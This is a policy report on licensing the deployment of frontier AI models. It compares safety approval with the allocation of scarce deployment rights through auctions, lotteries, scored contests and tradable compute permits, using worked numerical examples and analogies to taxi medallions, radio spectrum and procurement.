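# Licensing the Deployment of Advanced AI: When to Approve and How to Allocate

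## Safety approval and the right to deploy: two separate permissions

A licensing regime for advanced AI requires developers to get a government's permission before they deploy a system, or offer it to users. Such regimes are meant for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Licensing may involve two decisions. One is whether a system is safe enough to deploy. The other is which developers may deploy, and it is needed only if not every developer with a safe system may do so. The two decisions need different evidence and can come in either order, and the order affects how much developers spend and what they spend it on.

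### What a licence adds to liability

Under liability law, a court can make a company pay after its product injures people. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care beforehand, but no company can pay out more than it owns, and damages do not undo a death. A licensing requirement applies earlier, making an activity unlawful until someone has shown that it meets a standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction between licences and the penalties that a regulator imposes once a company has broken a rule. It notes that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require some form of permission in advance.

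*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed scheme for licensing frontier models, recounts the disaster that led the United States to require evidence of safety for new drugs. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. The firm's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time inspectors recovered the last of it. The next year Congress made firms submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

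The laboratory did clear the elixir, but it tested the wrong properties. A licence protects the public only as well as the test behind it, and only if the regulator has time to use that test. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects. For frontier AI, the tests are a known weak point. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field lacked robust, comprehensive evaluation methods. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate.

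A requirement only to file papers is weaker than a licence, because a developer can file and then deploy without waiting for approval. Surveys of AI law do not always separate the two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment framework, combines "approval, licensing or filing requirements" in a single indicator, so a country could meet it without having any power to stop a release.

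### A driving test and a taxi medallion

Safety approval is a finding by a regulator, or its assessor, that a system meets the safety standard for a stated use. The British driving test is an everyday example. Examiners have no quota of passes, according to *Driving test myths*, a page from the government's Ready to Pass campaign. Anyone who drives to the required standard passes, so one learner's pass doesn't reduce another's chances.

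A deployment right is permission to offer a system to users. It is scarce only if the number of holders or the amount of use is limited, and allocation is the step that decides who receives a scarce right. A familiar example is the taxi medallion, the permit that lets a New York cab pick up passengers who hail it in the street. State and local law fix the number of medallions. New York uses both kinds of permission. It grants a driver licence to applicants who meet its requirements, which include a drug test, fingerprinting and several courses. At the end of 2025, 180,169 people held a driver licence, but only 13,589 taxis could take street hails, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The number of taxis has barely changed since February 2014, when it stood at 13,605 after an auction of 168 medallions, according to the commission's *TLC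 Auctions 168 Wheelchair-Accessible Individual Taxicab Medallions* (2014).

A limit on AI deployment would have gaps, as the medallion limit does. About 103,700 other licensed vehicles in New York carry passengers who book ahead, and they don't need medallions. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a developer may never release a model widely, and may use it to create intellectual property that it sells in some other form. A cap on public release would not affect that developer.

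### Four arrangements

Suppose developers A, B, C and D all want to deploy their systems. The systems of A, B and C would pass the safety tests, and D's would fail. Where the law limits how many developers can hold the right to deploy, it allows two and gives the rights to the highest bidders. D bids the most, then A, then B, then C.

| Arrangement | What happens | Who deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | The regulator tests all four systems; the law sets no limit on holders | A, B and C |
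| Approval first | The regulator tests all four systems; only developers that passed may bid | A and B |
| Allocation first | All four bid; D and A win; the regulator then tests the winners' systems | A at once; D's right lies idle, or passes to B if B's system is approved |
| Bundled permit | One decision settles both safety and who holds the rights | Two of the four, possibly including D if the decision comes before the flaw is visible |

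In this example, approval first requires the regulator to do four safety reviews. Allocation first requires only two, or three if D's right passes to B, which helps when reviewers are hard to find. But it also means a developer can win a right that it may never be able to use. The term "bundled permit" is also used more broadly for any single decision that grants several permissions, such as permission to build a plant and to operate it. A staged permit is a series of decisions, each allowing the next step, such as limited release and then general release.

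New York City auctions taxi medallions before it checks whether the winner qualifies to own one. Under the rules in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Sale of Taxicab Medallions* (2013), anyone may bid on a medallion that the city has revoked and repossessed. After the auction, the commission reviews the highest bidder's fitness to hold a taxi licence. If it rejects that bidder, the sale passes to the second-highest bidder, who must pass the same review. If that bidder also fails, the auction is void. Buyers of newly created medallions also prove that they qualify after winning the auction. They get their deposit back if they do not qualify, but lose it if they make no attempt to meet the requirements.

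Little happens between a medallion auction and the check on the winner. Under the rules for new medallions, buyers have about ninety days to complete the purchase and arrange to buy a suitable car. With a frontier model, the interval may be much longer and the spending much larger. Three terms from economics help describe it. A sunk cost is money that its owner has already spent and cannot recover. A race is a competition in which a developer gets a larger reward by arriving before its rivals. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it.

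A taxi buyer who fails the check can resell the car and lose only part of its price, but a model that fails its safety review may have no other use. The money behind it then becomes stranded spending, meaning money already spent that has no use if the regulator refuses approval. In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over a hundred million dollars each. It also describes a race, in which developers compete for a very large reward for being first, and an externality, in which the risk spreads across whole populations that receive little of that reward. The race favours developers that cut safety work short. Both the race and the externality push developers towards risky spending, meaning spending that raises the chance of harm, above all on speed or capability before anyone has established safety.

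### From training to general release

A frontier model reaches its users in stages rather than through a single act of deployment. The developer first trains a network on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Further training adapts the model to particular tasks and makes it more likely to decline dangerous requests. The finished weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who obtains that file effectively has the model, so theft becomes a danger well before any release. This is one reason some proposals also require a permit before training.

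The next stage is internal use, in which staff run the model for tests and for their own work, and paid testers try it out. Anderljung and colleagues say such use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it.

A limited release gives selected outsiders access to a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic began in April with roughly 50 organisations and on June 2 announced an expansion to 200.

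General release makes the model available to the public through a chatbot, an interface that other companies' software can call, or weights that anyone can download. A developer can switch off a chatbot but cannot recall weights that others have copied, and copying can turn a limited release into a general one without anyone's permission. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites.

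Models also change after release. Customers train them further on their own data and connect them to other tools, and users find better ways to prompt them. Telling a model to reason step by step, for example, considerably improved its answers. A safety finding therefore applies to a model as it was on a certain date, with the tools it had then. Anderljung and colleagues allow for this by making a deployment licence depend on continued compliance, so the regulator can withdraw it.

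### Licensing proposals, and how scarcity enters

Most proposals to license AI require only safety approval. The idea gained prominent backers in 2023. *Certified Safe* lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, and the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who published a legislative framework that September. Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest proposal that year. A developer would receive a deployment licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards, regardless of how many rivals had already passed. It might also need a development licence, with conditions such as protection against theft. Anderljung and colleagues worried about having too few developers, because the rules could burden new entrants, and they suggested subsidies for smaller organisations.

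Later proposals for safety approval added procedure but kept this basic form. *Certified Safe* borrows from the certification of new aircraft types. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above some threshold of computing power. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and on experiments to test each one. A model that met them all would receive a card stating the conditions of its deployment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would have developers argue the case for a model's safety before development begins. In June 2026, OpenAI itself called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, with independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

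A government can still make permission to deploy scarce. A legislature could cap the number of developers, as New York caps taxis, or, less visibly, limit computing power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out very large training runs only with a cryptographic licence, a digital key that an authority issues and can decline to renew. If the authority gives a key to every developer that passes an audit, it is only granting approval. Once it also fixes the total amount of computing, it is allocating too, because each key leaves less for everyone else.

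Early access creates scarcity among users. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, provides for developers and the federal government to jointly choose "trusted partners" who receive certain frontier models before others do. A bank on the list can search its own software for flaws sooner than other banks can, and before attackers have a comparable tool. Mondaq notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing the partners.

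A shortage of assessors can ration a permission that the law treats as open to all, as the driving test shows. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) found that learners waited an average of 22 weeks in September 2025, up from just over five in early 2020, according to the office's summary, *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog*. The testing agency had failed to recruit enough examiners, and third parties were booking many of the slots, often with automated bots. Although there was no limit on how many learners could pass, the limited number of tests led to a resale market, where some learners reportedly paid as much as £500 for a test with an official fee of £62. An AI regulator with too few qualified assessors could face similar problems and end up rationing approvals by order of arrival. The damage would be greater if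 developers were racing to deploy, because an early place in the queue would itself be worth money.

As of December 2026, the United States reviews frontier models before release under a nominally voluntary system, and the June order does not authorise a mandatory licence. No country appears to auction rights to deploy AI.

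## Whether to limit deployment rights, and how to hand them out

A government that licenses AI must first decide whether to limit deployment rights. If it limits them, developers will spend money competing for them, and the selection method determines whether that money goes into speed, safety, lawyers or the public treasury.

### The case for a limit, and the case against

The main argument for a limit is that competition makes developers hurry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that total risk rises as more labs join a race. A limit would also make supervision easier, because a regulator with 12 qualified reviewers can assign four to each of three systems but only one to each of 12.

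Limiting the number of AI systems would reduce some kinds of harm but not others. Suppose 100 million people use AI, split equally among ten systems, and each system independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. The chance of at least one failure is 9.6%, compared with 3.0% if there were only three systems. But if a failure hurts all of a system's users and no one else, the expected number of people hurt is one million a year either way, because each of the three systems has 33 million users instead of 10 million. The limit helps if a single failure could do the same enormous damage however many users the system had, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Going from ten systems to three would then cut the expected damage by about 70%. All these systems have already passed the safety tests, so the limit guards against dangers that the tests miss.

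The first drawback of limiting deployment rights is market power, since fewer sellers can charge higher prices. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* warns that rules favouring monopoly make radio licences more valuable but leave the public worse off. A government that judged its policy by auction revenue would therefore be tempted to issue too few rights.

Users would also have fewer systems to fall back on. In the example above, shutting down one of three systems cuts off 33 million people instead of 10 million, which could make a regulator reluctant to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes a concern that critical sectors could come to depend too heavily on a few AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led public-private partnership to train frontier models, accepts that reducing the number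 of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one would concentrate power and could stifle different approaches.

Favouritism is another danger, as American broadcasting shows. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, describes how regulators gave away valuable licences to the applicants they judged most likely to serve the public interest. By one estimate, about 80% of the profits of VHF television stations came from the scarcity of their licences. The US Constitution barred the regulators from openly dictating programmes, but stations changed their programmes anyway to stay in the regulators' favour. A government that handed out a few very valuable rights to deploy AI chatbots could gain similar influence over what the chatbots tell people.

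A limit on deployment rights may not reduce the number of developers racing. If three developers compete for one right, all three still race, and each has more reason to hurry than if it could deploy as soon as its system passed. A limit reduces the number only if it removes some developers before they have spent heavily. It is therefore hard to justify unless either the danger is catastrophic and the tests are unreliable, or the regulator cannot supervise every system it approves. If the problem is supervision, hiring more reviewers instead would avoid most of the drawbacks of a limit.

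### The contest formula

Economists call a competition a "contest" if nobody gets their spending back, win or lose. Corchón's *The theory of contests* sets out the standard version, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A developer that spends 30 while its rivals together spend 70 has a 30% chance.

Let V be the value of the prize, x one developer's spending and X the spending of all the developers together. The developer's expected profit is V·x/X − x. It will keep spending until one more unit of money adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If there are N equal rivals, X is N times x, and the equation gives

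x = V(N − 1)/N²

For a prize worth 100, the formula gives these amounts:

| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

Removing one of three rivals lowers total spending from 66.7 to 50, but each remaining developer spends more because its chance of winning is better.

The formula is the same whatever the money buys, so whether the contest is dangerous or useful depends on how the right is awarded. The three rivals put 66.7 into speed if the right goes to the developer that finishes first, but they put the same amount into safety if it goes to the developer with the safest system.

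Corchón's more general formula raises each contestant's spending to a power that measures how strongly spending affects the odds. The table uses a power of one. If the power is one half, each of three rivals spends 11.1. If it is zero, spending has no effect on the odds, so nobody spends anything. This is the case in a lottery with fixed odds, which rewards neither speed nor safety.

These figures assume equal rivals who care only about their average profit. Real contestants may spend more than the formula predicts, as they did in many laboratory experiments cited in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*.

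### Auctions

In an auction, developers compete with money that goes to the government. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) treats this as the main attraction of auctions. Kwerel and Strack worked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States. Competing through hearings uses up the time of lawyers and engineers, whereas a winning bid is money transferred to the government, which can spend it on something useful. Auctions can also be quick. The FCC's first auction sold ten nationwide licences in five days in July 1994, for $617 million.

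Kwerel and Strack argue that auctions tend to award licences to the firms that value them most, and that these are generally the firms best able to serve customers. With AI, the highest bidder might be the least careful. Suppose two developers would each earn 100 from a deployment right, before safety costs. One plans to spend 10 on safety and the other 30. The first can bid up to 90 and the second only 70, so the less careful developer wins at a price just above 70. A strict safety standard narrows the gap by forcing both to spend the same minimum. Developers might also build more capable systems before the auction to make the right worth more to them, so some risky spending would remain.

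Auction winners can bid more than they can pay. The FCC let small businesses buy the C block, a group of mobile licences, on favourable credit terms, and some of the winners later declared bankruptcy. The C block winners together owed about $10 billion, and financial analysts feared that part of it would not be paid on time, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction* (1997).

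Kwerel and Strack reply that overpaying mainly hurts a firm's investors, because the price is a sunk cost and should not change what the firm charges or builds afterwards. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer close to bankruptcy has little left to lose if its system causes harm, and it needs revenue quickly. Requiring full payment at the time of sale would leave the developer with no debt to the government, but it could still owe lenders who financed its bid.

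### Lotteries

A lottery gives developers no reason to outspend each other once they have entered, but they may spend a great deal to enter. In the 1980s the FCC had to award two mobile phone licences in each of 734 local markets. It used hearings for the 30 highest-priority markets, then lotteries for the remaining 1,408 licences.

The licences were free, and each US citizen could enter once per market. Entrants had to show that they had the money and technical ability to build a phone network, so firms known as application mills sprang up to produce the engineering and financial documents. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett reports that his 1993 study with the economist Robert Michaels estimated that applicants had probably spent between $500 million and $1 billion applying, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Many winners then sold their licences to other companies,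 so the lottery did not settle who would run the networks.

A lottery with open entry can lead to spending even though the contest formula predicts none when the odds are fixed. The formula takes the number of contestants as given, but open entry attracts more of them. If the prize is worth 100 and an application costs 1, people have a reason to keep applying until there are 100 applicants, who together spend 100, the whole value of the prize.

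An AI regulator could limit a lottery for deployment rights to developers whose systems had passed the safety tests. Few firms can build a frontier model, so the regulator would be unlikely to receive a large number of applications, but it would need to stop a developer from entering several times through subsidiaries. The lottery would still give a system that barely passed the same chance as one that was far safer.

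### First to qualify

Some governments give a right to the first applicant who meets the requirements. From 1920 the United States leased federal land without proven oil and gas to "the first qualified applicant", according to Regulation (1985), a policy magazine. Almost anyone could qualify, because an applicant only had to be a US citizen or company that held less than the legal maximum of leased land.

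Qualifying to deploy a frontier model would be much harder, because the developer would need to build the model and get it through the safety tests. Being first would then depend on doing both quickly, so the three rivals in the earlier example would put their 66.7 into arriving early. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind in a race to unsafe choices. The experiment was short and stylised, and its main findings came from exploratory analysis, but its result is consistent with this incentive to rush.

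First come, first served has worked well where a government wanted people to hurry. Hazlett notes research suggesting that it was the best way to assign radio frequencies in the early 1920s, when broadcasters were still discovering how the airwaves could be used. With frontier AI, the incentive to hurry is a problem, but a regulator could weaken it by treating all applications received within, say, six months as if they had arrived together. A developer would then gain nothing by applying in the first month instead of the fifth, though it would still have to meet the deadline.

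### Scored contests

A scored contest ranks applicants by published criteria, so the government can choose what they compete on. Suppose a developer's score is its safety spending to the power ¾ multiplied by its speed spending to the power ¼, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total score. Each developer then puts three quarters of its spending into safety and one quarter into speed. With three competing developers, the contest formula gives spending of 22.2 each, about 16.7 on safety and 5.6 on speed. If the score gave speed no weight, all 22.2 would go to safety.

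The score has to measure safety well, because developers will spend on whatever raises it, including training a system for a known test in ways that leave it just as dangerous in use. The criteria also have to survive legal challenges. The FCC long chose broadcasters through comparative hearings, in which judges weighed rival applicants against set criteria. Courts threw out those criteria in 1992 and the hearings stopped, according to *FCC seeks a better way to choose noncommercial spectrum licensees* (Conciatore, 1998). Six years later the agency was still looking for a new way to choose noncommercial stations, and it described the old system as costly, slow and arbitrary in effect.

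### An all-pay auction for safety

The Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction (CIRCA) is a proposal to reward developers for exceeding a safety standard. It is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid even if it loses. Each developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply with the regulator's standard. Developers submit their models by a deadline, and the regulator gives each model a compliance score. It rejects models that score below the minimum and clears the rest for deployment. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the developer of the safer model in each pair an extra reward, such as a tax credit.

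CIRCA therefore doesn't limit the number of deployment rights. It is meant to fix a weakness of ordinary safety approval, which is that developers gain nothing by exceeding the minimum standard. If meeting the standard costs 50, a developer will spend exactly 50, or won't deploy if deployment is worth less than 50 to it.

The May 2026 version of the proposal derives what each developer would spend in equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing its own bid while the others kept to theirs. Let p be the cost of meeting the standard, v the value of the extra reward to a particular developer, and F(v) the share of developers to whom the reward is worth v or less. The developer spends

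b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Suppose p is 50 and developers' valuations of the reward are spread evenly from 0 to 20. A developer that values it at 10 beats half of the others, so its expected reward is 5. The integral is 2.5, so the developer spends 52.5 in all, putting half of its expected reward into extra safety and keeping the other half as profit. A developer that values the reward at 20 spends 60.

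The reported gains are 20% in compliance, measured by what developers spend on it, and 15% in participation. These figures come from calculations that assume how the value of deployment is distributed across developers, not from trials with real companies. The comparison is with a minimum standard that carries no extra reward, so some of the gain in participation comes from offering developers more. In the model, the extra reward can be worth up to half of a developer's total value from taking part. For a frontier model, that could be billions of dollars, which the government would have to fund. When the standard is very cheap or very expensive to meet, participation barely changes.

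The equilibrium also depends on three strong assumptions: the regulator measures compliance correctly, more spending always produces a more compliant model, and developers know how the rewards vary across their rivals. The proposal tests the link between spending and compliance on image classifiers, where raising the share of training data from a minority group from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4. This result is weak evidence on whether more spending can reliably protect against catastrophic misuse.

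The basic model also leaves out racing between developers, since it assumes that deployment is worth the same to a developer whenever it happens and however many rivals deploy. In practice, a large advantage from deploying early could outweigh the extra reward for safety. Timing also matters if the regulator repeats the auction. A developer partway through training would then have a reason to submit an early version, because there is no penalty for losing the comparison.

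### Tradable permits

Tradable permits limit a total amount and let developers buy and sell shares of it. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes such a system for computing power. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the computing power available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for those runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

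Suppose a training run needs 100 units of computing and a permit costs $1 million. With a multiplier of 1.5, the developer needs 150 permits. If better safeguards lower the multiplier to 0.8, the developer needs only 80 and saves $70 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on the safeguards. Spare permits can go to the highest bidder.

The multiplier also weakens the cap. With 1,000 permits, developers can use 1,000 units of computing if all their multipliers are 1, but 2,000 if they are all 0.5. The higher total is reasonable if their training runs are half as risky. Christoph favours computing power because meters can measure it, whereas assessing what a model can do takes judgement. But evaluators also need judgement to set the multiplier, and developers would have a lot of money at stake in the result.

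Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds, and that monitoring could become a tool for government surveillance. Early carbon markets also issued too many permits, and prices crashed. A rich developer could buy permits just to keep them from rivals, but a limit on how many one company may hold would help, as Kwerel and Strack suggest for radio licences. Because these permits cover training, a developer would still need separate safety approval before deploying the model.

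The regulator must also decide how to hand out the first permits, which it can auction or give away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two common ways of giving them away in carbon markets. Grandfathering bases a company's share on its past use. At a rate of 90%, a developer that used 1,000 units of computing receives 900 permits, and a newcomer receives none. Developers who know this in advance have a reason to use more computing before the scheme begins, which could itself be risky. Benchmarking bases the share on a company's current output and a standard for how efficiently it should produce that output.

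Bornstein and Bedi's scheme rewards efficient use of computing to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Rewarding efficiency does not necessarily improve safety, because a developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more capable, and possibly more dangerous, model with the same number of permits.

### Official selection

Officials can also choose the recipients themselves, as they and developers do for early access under the US executive order of June 2026. This lets officials use secret intelligence and weigh considerations that no scoring rule anticipated. But it also gives applicants a reason to spend on lobbying and on hiring people the officials trust. If lobbying decides the outcome, three equal rivals for a prize worth 100 spend a combined 66.7 on it, without making their systems any safer.

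Lobbying may also lead officials to choose a worse firm. *Improper Selection of High-cost Producers in the Rent-Seeking Contest* (Palda, 1999) considers two firms competing for a monopoly licence. If one can produce the good for 50 and the other for 70, and the expensive firm wins because it lobbies better, society loses 20 on top of what both firms spent on lobbying. With AI, the better lobbyist might have the less safe system. Requiring every candidate to pass the same safety tests would limit the loss in safety. Officials could also publish their criteria and reasons, which would make bias easier to challenge but would invite the kind of litigation that ended the FCC's hearings.

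## Approval before or after allocation: a worked comparison

A government that limits deployment rights must decide whether to test systems before or after it allocates those rights. No published model appears to compare the two orders for AI. Gan's November 2026 review of AI race models covers how a reward for arriving first weakens safety, how splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, and how two firms pace themselves towards a rising safety threshold. It lists no model in which a regulator chooses the order. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction for safety that evaluates and rewards submitted models in a single process, so it does not address the choice either.

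The comparison below therefore uses invented round numbers. It can show which facts should decide whether approval comes before or after allocation, but not what those facts are for real developers.

### Three developers and one right

Suppose the law lets only one developer deploy, and the right to deploy is worth 100, both to its holder and to society. Three developers could each build a system ready for testing at a cost of 20. Each system independently has a 0.6 chance of passing the safety tests. The surplus is the expected value of deployment minus the developers' total building costs.

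If approval comes first, all three developers build before they know who will deploy, and together they spend 60. The chance that all three systems fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so the chance that at least one passes is 0.936. The expected value is 93.6, and subtracting the 60 spent leaves a surplus of 33.6. If a lottery among the approved systems decides who gets the right to deploy, each developer can expect a third of that surplus, 11.2, so all three have a reason to build.

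When allocation comes first, a lottery picks one developer before anyone builds, and that developer spends 20 building its system. If the regulator refuses the system, the right passes to the second developer, which then builds its own. If that is refused too, the right passes to the third. The probability that the second developer builds is 0.4, and for the third it is 0.16, so expected spending is 20 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16), or 31.2. The chance that a system is approved is still 0.936. The surplus is 62.4, before subtracting any cost of delay.

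The difference of 28.8 comes entirely from lower building costs. Developers spend 60 under approval first. On average, 18.7 of that goes on the system that reaches users, 24 on systems that fail, and 17.3 on systems that pass but do not get the right. Allocation first eliminates the 17.3 and cuts the money lost on failed systems to 12.5.

An auction among the approved systems would slightly improve the approval-first approach. If two or more systems passed, their developers would bid the price up to 100, so a developer would profit only if its system were the only one to pass. If three developers build, each has an expected return of 0.6 × 0.16 × 100, or 9.6, which is less than the 20 it costs to build. If two build, each has an expected return of 24. One developer would therefore stay out, and the surplus would rise to 44, still well below 62.4.

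### When approval first does better

If delay did no harm, allocation first would always be at least as good as approval first. Both orders would find an approvable system equally often, and under allocation first nobody pays for another system after one has passed. The advantage of approval first is that all the systems are ready at the same time, so a refusal does not delay deployment while a replacement is built.

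Let V be the value of the right, c the cost of building, p the chance of passing, and d the share of value that survives each round of delay. With three developers, the surpluses are:

Approval first: V[1 − (1 − p)³] − 3c

Allocation first: (pV − c)[1 + (1 − p)d + (1 − p)²d²]

In the second formula, each developer's turn is worth pV − c. The second turn happens only if the first system fails. Because it comes a round later, the formula multiplies both its benefit and its building cost by d. The table keeps V at 100 and varies the other inputs.

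| Cost of building | Chance of passing | Value kept per round | Approval first | Allocation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 100% | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 80% | 33.6 | 56.9 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 80% | 5.7 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 80% | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 100% | 50.7 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 80% | 50.7 | 46.8 |

Approval first wins clearly only in the last row, where building is cheap, passing is uncertain and delay greatly reduces the value. A large loss from delay is not enough on its own. At the original building cost and pass rate, allocation first would win even if a single refusal destroyed all the remaining value, because the first developer's turn alone is worth 40. A low pass rate is not enough either. In the third row, three systems cost 60 to build and produce an expected value of only 65.7. Even in the last row, allocation first would win if each round kept more than about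 90% of the value.

Allocation first avoids duplicate spending. Approval first is worth its extra cost when that cost is small and a refusal is likely and would take a long time to remedy. Frontier models are expensive to build, which favours allocation first. But training a replacement for a refused model takes time, and a model can lose much of its commercial value within months as rivals improve, which favours approval first.

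So far the example has treated building as expensive but harmless. If some of the money is risky spending, allocation first has a further advantage. Suppose every finished system, approved or not, carries an expected harm of 5 to outsiders, because thieves might steal it or staff might misuse it. This harm reduces the surplus by 15 under approval first and by 7.8 under allocation first. With the inputs in the last row, an expected harm of about 3.4 per system would cancel the advantage of approval first.

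The example also assumes that the systems fail independently of one another. But developers who train their models in similar ways may well produce similar flaws. In the extreme case, where all three systems pass or fail together, the two spare systems add no value. With the original inputs, approval first then yields 60 in value for 60 in spending, a surplus of zero. Allocation first yields a surplus of 40, because nobody else builds a system after the first is refused.

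### What a refusal costs the regulator

The order of approval and allocation also determines how much value a regulator gives up by refusing approval. Using the original inputs, suppose the regulator has doubts about the safety of a finished system that would produce a value of 100 if approved. The value lost by refusing it, leaving aside the harm avoided, depends on what happens after the refusal.

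If approval comes first, two rival systems are ready. The chance that at least one passes is 0.84, so the regulator can expect a value of 84 without the doubtful system, and refusing it loses 16. If allocation comes first, the two rivals have not started building. They still offer an expected value of 84, but they would have to spend an average of 28 to produce it, so the net value is 56 and refusal loses 44. If the law does not let the right pass to anyone else, refusal loses the full 100.

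Suppose the doubtful system has an expected harm of 30. Refusing it loses 16 in value under approval first and 44 under allocation first, so a regulator that weighed harm against lost value would refuse it under approval first and approve it under allocation first, even though the written safety standard was the same. Delay widens this gap. If only 80% of the value remains after each round, the loss from refusal rises to about 58 under allocation first but stays at 16 under approval first.

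The developer also has more reason to contest a refusal under allocation first, because approval would have brought it 100 for certain. Under approval first, a system that passes must still win the lottery against any rivals that pass, and its chance of doing so is 0.52. The developer therefore loses an expected 52 from a refusal, and has about half as much reason to lobby or sue. Ways to protect a regulator from such pressure are discussed later in this report, but part of the pressure comes from the order of approval and allocation.

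With the inputs in the last row of the table, refusal costs 49 under approval first and about 69 under allocation first. Rivals that are ready are a weaker fallback if they are unlikely to pass, and no fallback if all the systems share the same flaw.

### The same choice in procurement

Manufacturers face a similar choice when they buy parts, because they can check a new supplier before or after it bids. In *Now or Later?*, Zhang, Chen and Katok (2021) model a buyer with one trusted supplier and several untested ones. Each check costs the buyer money, and each new supplier passes with a known probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking after the auction is cheaper when checks are expensive enough, new suppliers are likely enough to pass, or there are enough new suppliers.

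These conditions resemble those in the AI example, where high costs and high pass rates also favour allocation first. Having many developers does too. With the original inputs, adding a fourth developer under approval first would raise spending by 20 but expected value by only 3.8. Across the 19,635 combinations of inputs that Zhang and colleagues computed, a buyer who always chose whichever order was cheaper paid about 33% less on average than one who always checked first.

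The drawback of checking late is that suppliers bid higher prices, because the lowest bidder may fail the check and leave the contract to someone else. In one auction that Zhang and colleagues trace, each of four new suppliers has a 50% chance of passing. One of them could do the work for $18,000. It plans to drop out at $26,640 while all four are still bidding, but at $44,710 once only one rival is left.

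A supplier that has already qualified may bid even less aggressively. *When Does It Pay to Delay Supplier Qualification?* (Wan, Beil and Katok, 2012) studies one such supplier competing with a single newcomer. If the qualified supplier's costs are high, its best strategy is to drop out at the opening price and hope the newcomer fails the check. In laboratory experiments, people playing this role bid somewhat more aggressively than predicted, which makes late checking more attractive than the theory implies.

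The runner-up for an AI deployment right could likewise bid low and wait for the regulator to refuse the winner. Because it would gain from a refusal, it would have a reason to send the regulator evidence against the winner's system. Some of that evidence would be useful, but the regulator would have to treat it with suspicion.

Gillen, Gretschko and Rasch (2016), in *Pre-auction or post-auction qualification?*, find that qualifying bidders after the auction is more efficient overall, but that the auctioneer prefers to qualify them beforehand when qualification is expensive for them. A treasury that auctioned AI licences for revenue might therefore want to qualify bidders at a different stage than a safety regulator would.

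AI licensing differs from procurement in two ways, one favoring allocation before approval and the other favoring approval first. A parts supplier already has a factory, so allocating first saves only the cost of inspecting it. It can save far more in AI licensing, because a developer may have to spend billions before there is anything to inspect. But in both procurement models that compare costs, the buyer has a trusted supplier to fall back on, while a regulator that refuses the only finished system may have no other system to approve.

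### Who wins an auction held before approval

The example used a lottery to choose the first developer. The result would differ with an auction before approval, because developers would have to bid based on their own estimates of which systems will pass.

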